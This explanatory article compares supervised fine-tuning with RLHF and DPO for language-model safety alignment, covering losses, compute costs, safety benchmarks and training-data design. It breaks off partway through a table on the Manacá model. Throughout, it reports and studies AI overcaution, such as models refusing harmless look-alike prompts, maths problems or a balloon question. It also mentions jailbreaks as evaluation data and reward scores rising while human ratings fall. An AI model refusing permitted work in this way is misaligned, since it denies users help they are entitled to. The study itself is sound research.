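# Supervised fine-tuning alone for safety alignment: when a model can be made safe and useful without preference optimisation

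## What do supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation each teach about safety?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Safety alignment is further training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, such as one for a working scam email, while still helping with everything else. Most of this training takes one of two forms. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Preference optimisation uses comparisons between answers to make the preferred ones more likely relative to the rejected ones. Developers of leading models commonly do both, starting with SFT. Many safety studies stop after SFT, and whether this leaves their models less safe or useful depends first on what each kind of training can teach.

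### From base model to assistant

Before either stage, pretraining produces a base model by training a network to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text. A base model that receives a question may repeat it or add more questions, because plenty of real text does that. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) call this an objective mismatch in *RLHF Deciphered*, because pretraining fits the statistics of language while the user wants something done. Pretraining favours refusals only where the training text contains them.

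Post-training closes the gap in stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages, describes the usual order. SFT on instructions paired with good responses comes first and produces an instruct model, which answers instructions. Preference optimisation follows, and then reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) uses the same order in an open recipe, and *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, a preference method and reinforcement learning as the standard parts of current post-training. However, many models released as "instruct models" have already been through preference optimisation, so a study that adds only SFT to one of them is not studying SFT in isolation.

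### What the SFT loss contains

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For one request and one example answer, *RLSR* (2025), a paper on instruction following, gives the SFT loss as

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ the example answer, $N$ the number of tokens in the answer, $y_i$ its $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ the tokens before that one. The model's adjustable parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to request $x$. The loss reaches zero only if the model would give the example answer with certainty. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) set the loss to zero on the request's tokens when training Meta's chat models, so that the models learned to write answers rather than users' questions.

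Suppose a user asks for a phishing email and, for simplicity, the model has only three possible answers. It gives a flat refusal with probability 0.2, the phishing email with probability 0.5, and an explanation of how to spot phishing with probability 0.3. The training set pairs the request with the refusal, so the loss is $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$. If the refusal consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.4 and 0.5, adding their losses gives the same total, $0.92 + 0.69 = 1.61$. Each training step raises both token probabilities. When the refusal's probability reaches 0.6, the loss has fallen to 0.51.

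Probabilities add up to one, so the other two answers now share 0.4 instead of 0.8. SFT therefore makes the phishing email less likely, but only as a by-product. The loss has no term for bad answers and does not depend on how the remaining 0.4 is divided. It is 0.51 whether the model writes the email with probability 0.05 and the explanation with probability 0.35, or the reverse. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the loss also does not reward plausible answers missing from the dataset, such as the explanation in this example.

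SFT on good answers can also make bad answers more likely. In a pilot study for *ORPO* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons between chatbot replies. The rejected answers, which the model never trained on, became more probable along with the preferred ones, and some ended up more probable than the preferred ones. SFT had moved the model towards dialogue in general, which included the bad replies. It is less clear how far this applies to refusals, because a refusal and a compliant answer often differ from the first word ("Sorry" against "Sure") and so compete more directly than two chatty replies do.

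Chaudhari and colleagues describe SFT as behaviourist because it trains a model to copy good summaries without specifying what makes a summary good. Similarly, a safety dataset contains cases on either side of a boundary, which the model has to infer.

### RLHF: scoring the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) includes judgements of bad answers in training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They began with SFT on human-written demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. People then ranked several model answers to each of another 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores an answer to a given prompt. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts without human labels,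 and an algorithm called PPO adjusted it towards answers that scored well.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the goal of that last step as a quantity for training to maximise. In shortened notation it is

$$J(\theta) = \text{average of } r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \cdot \text{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first part is the average score $r(x,y)$ that the reward model gives, over the training prompts $x$, to answers $y$ produced by the model being trained. Training on a model's own current answers is called on-policy. The second part penalises the model for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model, which is normally the one that came out of SFT. Drift is measured by the KL divergence (KL), which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ sets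 how heavily drift is penalised. Without the penalty, training can push the model towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. Touvron and colleagues found that the penalty reduced cases where answers got high reward scores but poor human ratings.

The objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. In the phishing example, suppose the reward model gives +1 to the refusal, +1 to the explanation and −1 to the email. With $\beta = 1$, their probabilities move from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to about 0.35, 0.53 and 0.12. With $\beta = 0.5$, which weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the email drops to about 0.02. The email becomes less likely because it has a low score, and the explanation becomes more likely even though nobody wrote it as a demonstration. Both changes depend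 on the reward model scoring the answers correctly.

Preference optimisation also takes a lot of data. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues stopped at 27,540 demonstrations but collected over 1.4 million comparisons. A team can avoid the labelling by using a reward model that someone else has already trained. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses a public one, so its RLHF stage needs only prompts.

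### DPO: the same goal without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective by a shorter route. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to express the reward through the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, depends on the request alone. A comparison between two answers to the same request involves only the difference of their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model. Let $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ stand for how much likelier, on a log scale, an answer has become since training began. The loss for one comparison is then

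$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

and training lowers its average over the dataset. Each training item is a triple: a request $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the safety version that Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, set out, the chosen answer is the safe one and the rejected answer the harmful one.

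At the start the model equals its frozen copy, so both values of $\Delta$ are zero and the loss is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Suppose training doubles the refusal's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 and halves the phishing email's from 0.5 to 0.25. With $\beta = 0.5$, the setting Zhao and colleagues used, the loss drops to about 0.41. Each step pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, and pushes harder on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Unlike the SFT loss, this loss includes a term for the harmful answer. However, it depends only on the gap between the two values of $\Delta$, so it can shrink without the refusal becoming more likely.

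DPO requires bad answers as well as good ones. Rafailov and colleagues sample both from the SFT model and have people choose the better one, but they note that practitioners would rather reuse public preference datasets. Either way, the pairs are fixed before training begins, which makes the method off-policy. The *Rufus-Air* recipe therefore uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO, so that the feedback applies to what the model currently writes.

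### Measuring the utility-safety balance

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones. Safety tax is the loss of general ability, for instance in maths or factual knowledge, through safety training. A good utility-safety balance means that all three are low. Attack success alone is easy to reduce to zero, as an example with three invented models shows. Each model faces 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless look-alikes and 100 maths problems.

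| Invented model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Answers everything | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Carefully trained | 5 | 8 | 68 |

The top row has the lowest attack success rate, but nobody would use that model. Real training runs can also drift towards refusing too much. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a model whose safety data consisted only of harmful requests with refusals complied with just 0.2% of disguised attacks, but it refused 54.4% of harmless prompts written in the same disguised style.

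Four tests recur in this literature:

- HarmBench, from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text only, and for most of these a trained classifier decides whether an answer exhibits the behaviour.
- StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, has 313 forbidden prompts and a graded score: zero for a refusal, otherwise the average of how specific and how convincing the answer is, on a scale from 0 to 1.
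- WildJailbreak, the dataset from *WildTeaming at Scale*, contains 262,000 training examples and a test set of 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 250 disguised harmless ones.
- XSTest, from Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, has 250 safe prompts with alarming vocabulary ("How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?") and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.

Attack success rates also depend heavily on how responses are judged. The simplest method searches for stock refusal phrases and counts any response without one as a successful attack. Souly and colleagues found that this method scored answers 0.48 higher on average than human graders did, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and got a success rate of 96.0% by refusal phrases and 2.7% by StrongREJECT's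 criteria. Many of the responses that the phrase search counted as successes only translated the request back into English.

Better judges still make mistakes: *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) measured 89.5% accuracy for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for HarmBench's classifier against human labels on 400 responses. Both are wrong roughly one time in nine, so a gap of two or three points between an SFT model and a DPO model deserves little weight by itself.

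### Where a safety prompt can appear

A safety prompt $s$ is text, placed before the user's request, that tells the model to behave safely. It can be one line, like Llama 2's "You are a safe and responsible assistant", or a policy of several pages. It can enter at three points, and it is not always clear which ones a study used.

A safety prompt $s$ can be included when a model generates the example answers. The answers then come from $\pi(y \mid s, x)$ and are safer than those the model would give without it. Touvron and colleagues did this for Llama 2, then trained the model on the safer answers with the prompt removed, a technique called context distillation.

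The training input can also include a system prompt $s$, meaning instructions that precede the conversation. The SFT loss is then $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid s, x)$ instead of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the same substitution works in DPO. The system prompt is easy to miss in Zhao and colleagues' paper because they leave it out of their formulas and mention only in a footnote that their training inputs included it.

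A system prompt can also be present at inference, when people use the finished model. Röttger and colleagues tested Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model with and without its original system prompt. The model fully refused 38% of XSTest's safe requests with the system prompt and 14% without it. Adding a safety prompt to a small model from the French company Mistral raised its rate from 0.8% to 9.6%, and the model also complied with fewer unsafe requests. The parameters were the same in each comparison, so a published refusal rate describes a model and its system prompt together.

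A developer can choose each of the three independently. If $s$ is in the training input but missing at inference, training has made safe answers more likely when the input is $s$ followed by $x$, and the model's response to $x$ alone changes only as far as that effect generalises.

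## Why do many safety studies stop at supervised fine-tuning?

Safety studies that stop at supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually do so to save labour and computation. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) justifies working at the SFT stage on the grounds that RLHF needs several answers to every prompt, a lot of human labelling and more computation. Researchers also find a single training stage easier to interpret. And if a model can already recognise what is harmful, SFT may be enough. Each reason is partly right, but the savings are smaller than they were when people wrote most of the data.

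### Demonstrations and pairs

A preference pair needs the good answer that SFT uses, plus a worse answer and a judgement between them, but good demonstrations are expensive too. Lu and colleagues note that an earlier SFT study, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, got its safe answers from another language model because human-written ones cost too much.

Once models write the answers, a preference pair takes only slightly more work to produce than a demonstration. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues started with 100 human-written harmful prompts per language and used a language model to rephrase them into many more. Two models then answered each prompt and GPT-4 picked the better answer, which gave 5,457 safety examples. DPO trained on both answers and SFT on the preferred one. A pair therefore needed one extra generated answer and one call to GPT-4, and the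 main SFT runs needed that call anyway to decide which answer to imitate.

Demonstrations also need checking. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe open models built by Swiss public institutions. The team found that the answers in a public safety dataset refused some harmless requests and occasionally complied with dangerous ones. They regenerated the answers with GPT-OSS-120B-Safeguard, a version of OpenAI's open-weight model, and had another model verify them. A team that can do this has most of what it needs to make preference pairs.

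Lu and colleagues found an even cheaper source, which is the model's own bad behaviour. They fine-tuned a base model on ordinary instructions, which left it willing to answer harmful requests, and collected 1,000 of its harmful answers. Training then combined two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda L_{\text{EMD}}$$

The SFT term applies to the ordinary data, and the other term, weighted by $\lambda$, applies to the harmful answers. $L_{\text{EMD}}$ falls as the model's predicted next token becomes less similar in meaning to the one in the harmful answer. Training with this loss brought the harmfulness scores of Llama 7B's answers to 518 toxic prompts close to zero. KTO, a preference method that does not need paired answers, improved safety much less on the same data. Lu and colleagues call their method SFT because of where it sits in the pipeline, but its loss also penalises bad answers,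 so the result is weak evidence that imitation alone is enough.

### What the computation costs

The best-known compute figures come from InstructGPT, and Türkoğlu (2026) repeats them in *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers. SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second) and reinforcement learning with PPO took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. PPO therefore used about 12 times as much compute as SFT, although the two together used less than 2% as much as pretraining. The PPO figure includes some continued pretraining that Ouyang and colleagues mixed in to protect general ability, and neither the SFT nor the PPO figure covers human labelling.

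Those numbers are now out of date. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared methods on the same code and hardware, using Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Instruct models and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. SFT used the correct solutions, and DPO used pairs made from the models' own attempts. The table gives the training compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one H100 chip running for an hour.

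| Model size (parameters) | SFT | DPO | Online reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 0.07 | 6.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.23 | 0.33 | 2.8 |
| 7 billion, with LoRA | 5.5 | 6.0 | not run |

LoRA is a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. At Li's price of about $3 per GPU-hour, the 7-billion-parameter run cost $16.50 with SFT and $18 with DPO, a difference too small to explain why a study would skip DPO. The gap was much larger for reinforcement learning, which cost about 12 times as much as SFT at 1.5 billion parameters and nearly 90 times as much at 0.5 billion.

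Li tested models on mathematics and ran no safety tests. SFT and DPO should need fairly similar amounts of compute for safety training, since the amount depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text. Reinforcement learning would probably need more compute for safety than for mathematics, because a program can check a maths answer but a safety reward usually needs another model as judge. The accuracy results carry over less well. SFT scored 54.4% to DPO's 49.1% at 1.5 billion parameters, but 76.4% to DPO's 83.9% at 7 billion, partly because of how the models formatted their answers.

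Memory is a somewhat better reason to stop at SFT. DPO keeps a frozen reference copy of the model, which takes 14 GB for 7 billion parameters at two bytes each. With LoRA, the original weights stay unchanged and can serve as the reference, so DPO does not need a second copy. RLHF with PPO still needs a reward model and must generate answers during training.

SFT also has fewer settings to get wrong. One of Li's reinforcement learning variants reduced the smallest model's accuracy from 19.56% to 0.15%. Two DPO runs at 3 billion parameters that differed only in random seed scored 16.45% and 12.43%. However, none of the 19 DPO variants Li tried was significantly better than the original, so a team using DPO can ignore most of the published variants.

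DPO needs much more compute when it uses fresh answers from the model. Xu and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model this way on 24 nodes of four GPUs each, with eight of the nodes just running the judge. The run took less than 12 hours, so it used at most about 1,150 GPU-hours. The 70-billion-parameter model used 144 nodes for a similar time. Compute on this scale is out of reach for many university groups but minor for a developer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, puts all post-training of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at about 9 of 56 days, including repeated runs to find good settings.

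### Isolating the effect of a dataset

A researcher who wants to know whether a dataset makes models safer has a good reason to stop after SFT. If the models then went through DPO, some of the difference between them could come from how each one responded to the preference pairs. *WildTeaming at Scale* compared safety datasets using SFT alone. It removed the refusals from a general instruction mixture called Tulu2Mix, then added different safety datasets. With WildJailbreak added, the model did 85.1% better on HarmBench, in relative terms, than one trained on the original mixture with its refusals intact. Existing public safety data gave mediocre results.

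The comparison works only if the remaining data has little safety content of its own. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, took similar care with its general data, excluding everything from one known safety dataset and every reply that opened with a refusal. It also fixed the random seed and reported the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) instead of picking the best one.

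Cleaning the fine-tuning data cannot change what the model was trained on earlier. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and examples of step-by-step reasoning in a late phase of Olmo 3's base training, so even a "base" model may already have been trained on some of the kinds of data normally used in SFT.

### Does the model already know?

The most ambitious argument for SFT is that pretraining has already taught the model what harm is and what a refusal looks like, so fine-tuning on a few demonstrations should be enough to make it act on that knowledge. Researchers sometimes call the general version of this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis.

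The amounts of data fit this account. *WildTeaming at Scale* found a significant gain in safety from 2,000 examples. Lu and colleagues used 1,000 harmful answers, equal to about 0.5% of their ordinary data, and they give the corresponding figure for *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* as 3%.

Apertus 1.5 provides more direct evidence. Xu and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter model after each stage on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. It scored 51.7% after SFT and 53.4% at the end of post-training. Between those two points, its refusal rate on the hard part of OR-Bench, which consists mostly of harmless requests that look harmful, rose from 3.6% to 81.5%. The training after SFT therefore changed which requests the model would answer but had little effect on its hazardous knowledge. The team also tested copies of the model edited to remove refusals, because anyone who downloads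 an open model can make that edit.

However, a model might also learn a crude rule from a small dataset. *How I Aligned Your Model* added short, harmless requests beginning with words like "Write" or "Explain", because its safety data otherwise paired short requests almost entirely with refusals. A model could fit such data by refusing short commands regardless of whether they were harmful.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it does not favour SFT in particular, because training on preference comparisons can also activate existing knowledge. Most of the rise in refusals in Apertus 1.5 came from DPO. The hypothesis explains why safety training needs little data, but not which loss to use.

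### Two meanings of "SFT alone"

The meaning of "SFT alone" depends on the starting model. SFT is the only post-training a base model receives, whereas an instruct model has already been through earlier stages, often including preference optimisation. Meta, for instance, applied RLHF to Llama 2's chat models before releasing them.

| Starting point | Examples | What a good safety result shows |
|---|---|---|
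| Base model | Lu and colleagues: Llama 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Post-training at the SFT stage was enough, given what pretraining supplied |
| Model after instruction SFT | Aakanksha and colleagues: an early Aya 23 8B; *How I Aligned Your Model*: Olmo 3 7B after SFT, among others | The new data helped, on top of earlier demonstrations |
| Finished instruct model | Li: Qwen 2.5 Instruct (mathematics only) | The new data helped a model that may owe much of its behaviour to preference training |

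Model labels are not always reliable. Aakanksha and colleagues call their Aya checkpoint a "pre-trained base model", although it had already been through instruction tuning. Li chose instruct models because most practitioners start from them. That choice is sensible for practical advice, but experiments on instruct models cannot show what SFT does by itself.

The measured benefit of a safety dataset can depend heavily on the model it is used to train. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, with one answer per request and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge. The base model gave harmful help 39.0% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the instruct model after SFT and 3.9% for the finished instruct model. A new safety dataset could therefore lower the base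 model's rate by up to 39 points, but the finished model's by less than four.

Over-refusal can mislead in the opposite direction. Someone who fine-tuned the finished 8-billion-parameter Apertus model on refusals would start from an 81.5% refusal rate on OR-Bench's hard prompts. Without testing the model first, they might blame their own SFT data for over-refusal that was already there. Xu and colleagues warn that some of those prompts should be refused, so the change in refusal rate between stages is more informative than the rate itself.

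The Olmo and Apertus teams both publish a checkpoint from after SFT, so researchers can start with a model that follows instructions but has not had its developer's later preference training.

### What developers do

Neither team stops at SFT for its main chat models. They do, however, put their safety data in quite different places.

Olmo 3 Instruct follows the usual order of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused most of this recipe, reproduces the data mix. Three safety datasets contribute 110,295 of the about 2.1 million SFT examples, and 26,671 pairs to DPO.

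In Latif and colleagues' tests, nearly all of the safety improvement came from SFT. On AILuminate, another set of harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter model's unsafe rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% after SFT. DPO then raised it, and the finished model was at 9.8%. That doubling is hard to dismiss, whereas the 0.9-point difference on SORRY-Bench could easily be noise. The later stages may also have reduced needless refusals, which these tests couldn't detect because they used only harmful requests.

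Apertus 1.5 does most of its safety training after SFT. Only about 16,000 of the 3.7 million text examples in SFT (roughly 0.4%) concern safety. SFT is followed by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and then DPO. The smaller model also has a final stage based on the Swiss AI Charter, a set of principles that *Apertus* (2025), the report on the previous generation, prints in full. In this stage, the model answers a prompt from a set of 8,354 safety prompts, and a judge that has the charter writes feedback on the answer. Training then brings the model's predictions without the feedback in its prompt closer to those it makes with the feedback. This stage took two hours on 128 GPUs.

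The refusal rate on OR-Bench's hard prompts rose from 3.6% after SFT to 7.6% after reinforcement learning, 79.0% after DPO and 81.5% after the charter stage. The judge in the DPO stage scored answers only for helpfulness, but it may have counted a refusal as the more helpful reply to a suspicious request, which could explain the jump. Direct harmful requests from HarmBench succeeded against the finished model only 1.3% of the time, but jailbreaks written by people still worked 31.5% of the time.

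Some developers also try reinforcement learning specifically for safety. In an experiment for the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team applied it to Qwen3-4B, using harmful prompts from WildJailbreak.

So for these developers SFT alone is a research convenience. They have reasons to run the later stages that have little to do with safety. Preference training raised the smaller Apertus model's average across 37 benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8%, with a gain of 13.0 points in knowledge and 3.9 in safety. A developer already running DPO can add safety pairs at little extra cost. Even if a dataset looks well balanced in an SFT-only study, this later training might weaken its effect, as in Olmo 3, or mask it with new refusals, as in Apertus.

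## Which examples make a model safe without making it refuse too much?

The balance between safety and over-refusal depends first on the SFT examples, although later training can weaken or hide what they teach. A developer chooses how many refusals to include, how much ordinary instruction data to mix with them, and whether to add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A model can learn to refuse from surprisingly few examples, but it is harder to teach it to refuse only when it should.

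### A few hundred refusals

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset written by a language model, plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. The harmful requests came from people hired to provoke a chatbot, and GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers, most of them refusals. The new models went through SFT alone, but they learned from the answers of a model that had already had preference training.

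Fine-tuned without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, roughly 2% to 5% of the training mix, made its answers much less harmful. General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a reading test, was 77.16% with no safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000.

Training with 2,000 safety examples made the model respond with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?". Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few such prompts. The phrasing of the harmful requests also mattered. Models trained on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied more often with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") than models trained on such instructions.

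More safety data does not always make a model safer. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into fine-tuning on school maths. With one safety dataset, a few examples cut attack success sharply, but a larger share sometimes raised it again, perhaps because the examples covered too few kinds of harm. Safer models also generally refused more of XSTest's safe prompts.

Repeating a small set of safety examples can also make a model safer. *AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,800 sensitive questions in Japanese with answers written by people, many of which help with care instead of refusing. The team added 1,464 of these examples to about 132,000 general ones and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter base model. The share of unsafe answers fell from 44.5% to 27.4%. When each safety example appeared 16 times, making up about 15% of the training mix instead of 1%, unsafe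 answers fell to 15.3%. Scores on a general chat test did not fall, but that test would probably miss the kind of over-refusal that Bianchi and colleagues found, and the team had yet to add borderline questions to the dataset.

### Harmless look-alikes

WildJailbreak, the dataset from *WildTeaming at Scale*, supplies look-alikes in bulk. It has four types of example:

- 50,050 direct harmful requests, such as one for a list of undercover operatives, with refusals
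- 50,050 direct harmless requests that sound alarming or touch on sensitive topics, with helpful answers
- 82,728 disguised harmful requests, which wrap the direct ones in two to seven tricks collected from real chats, with refusals
- 78,706 disguised harmless requests, which use the same tricks without harmful intent, with helpful answers

GPT-4 wrote the direct requests and GPT-3.5 the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the Llama 2 7B base model on 300,000 general examples without refusals and 50,000 of each type. Leaving out some of the types gave these results, in percent:

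| WildJailbreak data added | HarmBench requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Disguised harmless requests refused | XSTest safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| All four types | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Harmful only, direct and disguised | 5.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 | 10.0 |
| Direct only, harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 57.5 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Direct harmful only | 5.0 | 58.2 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
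| Disguised only, harmful and harmless | 20.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 6.8 |

Look-alikes made a large difference for disguised requests. Without them, the model seems to have learned to refuse anything written like a jailbreak. Training also needed both styles of request. The model trained only on direct requests still answered most disguised attacks, and the one trained only on disguised requests answered a fifth of the direct ones.

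Bianchi and colleagues saw refusals rise as they added safety data, but this did not happen when the data included harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The WildJailbreak team trained models on 150,000 general examples plus between 2,000 and 60,000 from WildJailbreak. Disguised attacks succeeded 9.5% of the time with 2,000 WildJailbreak examples and 2.3% with 60,000, while the refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts stayed between 6.8% and 8.8%.

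Yet the lack of look-alikes cannot fully explain the earlier result. The model whose only safety data was direct harmful requests also had no look-alikes in its training data, but it refused only 10.4% of XSTest's safe prompts. It trained on 15 times as much general data as Bianchi's models, and its example refusals were more detailed. Either difference could have reduced its refusals of safe prompts, and the two studies also judged refusals differently.

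General training examples can be a poor substitute for harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) made harmless versions of the harmful requests in their training set. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open it legally. They then fine-tuned a Llama 3 model that someone had already altered to stop refusing. Every run used harmful requests paired with refusals, plus either about 22,000 Alpaca examples or 248 of the matched harmless ones.

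The model refused 95.8% of school maths problems with Alpaca, but only 1.0% with the matched requests. On the hard part of OR-Bench, refusals fell from 99.9% to 59.2%, while attack success on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, but that could hardly explain the gap in maths. With Alpaca, the model had clearly learned to refuse far too broadly, so the matched requests would probably help less in a more ordinary run.

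Harmless look-alikes of harmful requests seem to work mainly near the boundary they illustrate. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of controlled refusal that includes political requests, found that adding verified look-alikes cut wrong refusals near that boundary by 48 percentage points in a Qwen model and 53 in R1. Correct refusals fell by only 3 and 4 points. Results on XSTest and on general harmful requests barely changed, so a developer probably needs look-alikes for each boundary that matters.

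How many examples to include is less clear. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tried 15 combinations and settled on 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples to reduce over-refusal. WildJailbreak also has roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, but these two cases don't establish a one-to-one ratio as a general rule.

### What the refusals say

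The wording of the refusals can matter as much as their number. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 of Bianchi's safety examples. They split each refusal into a stock sentence ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and the reasons that followed, then trained models on different versions of the refusals.

Llama 3.1 8B complied with 39% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on responses that gave the stock sentence followed by reasons. Moving the stock sentence to the end raised this to 60%, and removing it raised it to 71%. Compliance was highest, at 80%, when the reasons named the requested act, for example "Counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "This kind of behaviour is illegal".

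The loss of safety was small. Across two sets of harmful requests, Llama complied with 2% of each after training on the usual refusals and 4% to 5% after training on the best version. Mistral 7B's compliance rose somewhat more, from at most 1% to between 6% and 8%.

The SFT loss may explain this. When the responses to hundreds of alarming requests share one opening, the model can lower its loss by linking alarming words to "I'm sorry". After training on the stock sentences, Llama even refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. To predict a reason that names counterfeiting, the model has to pay more attention to what the user asked for.

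### Manacá: from a base model to a safe one

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) documents a model's development from base model to final test, including failed attempts. Manacá is a 1.72-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese that Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing trained from scratch. No other developer had post-trained it, so its behaviour cannot be due to preference training inherited from an existing instruct model.

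The instruction stage used 291,223 examples, about twice as many as the previous generation used. They included general instructions, language-understanding tasks rewritten as instructions, and synthetic examples from Claude and a Qwen model. Over three passes through the data, the loss on held-out examples fell from 1.35 to 1.20. The resulting model refused only about 1% to 3% of harmful requests.

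The team tried to fix this with DPO three times, twice on the first generation and once on the second:

1. With pairs from the harmful part of a public dataset, training over-optimised and did not improve the model.
2. With pairs of a good refusal and the model's own harmful answer, training ranked nearly every pair correctly, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests.
3. With about 28,400 pairs from other developers, plus another preference dataset, the second-generation model still complied.

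The second attempt is the most striking because its training figures looked nearly perfect. But those figures compare two finished answers and don't measure which one the model would start writing on its own. This is weak evidence against DPO in general, because the longest reported run of the second attempt lasted 153 steps and the models started out almost never refusing.

SFT worked for *Manacá-1B-Instruct* where DPO had failed. According to its Hugging Face page, safety SFT raised the first generation's refusal of harmful requests from 0% to 75%, and its over-refusal from 2.9% to 8.8%. For the second generation, the team followed *AnswerCarefully* in mixing refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests, and general data. They trained with LoRA and needed three rounds.

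| Round | Refusals | Helpful answers to harmless requests | General examples | Harmful requests refused, of 16 | Harmless requests refused, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 16 | 17 |
| v3 | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 14 | 8 |
| v4 | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 15 | 4 |

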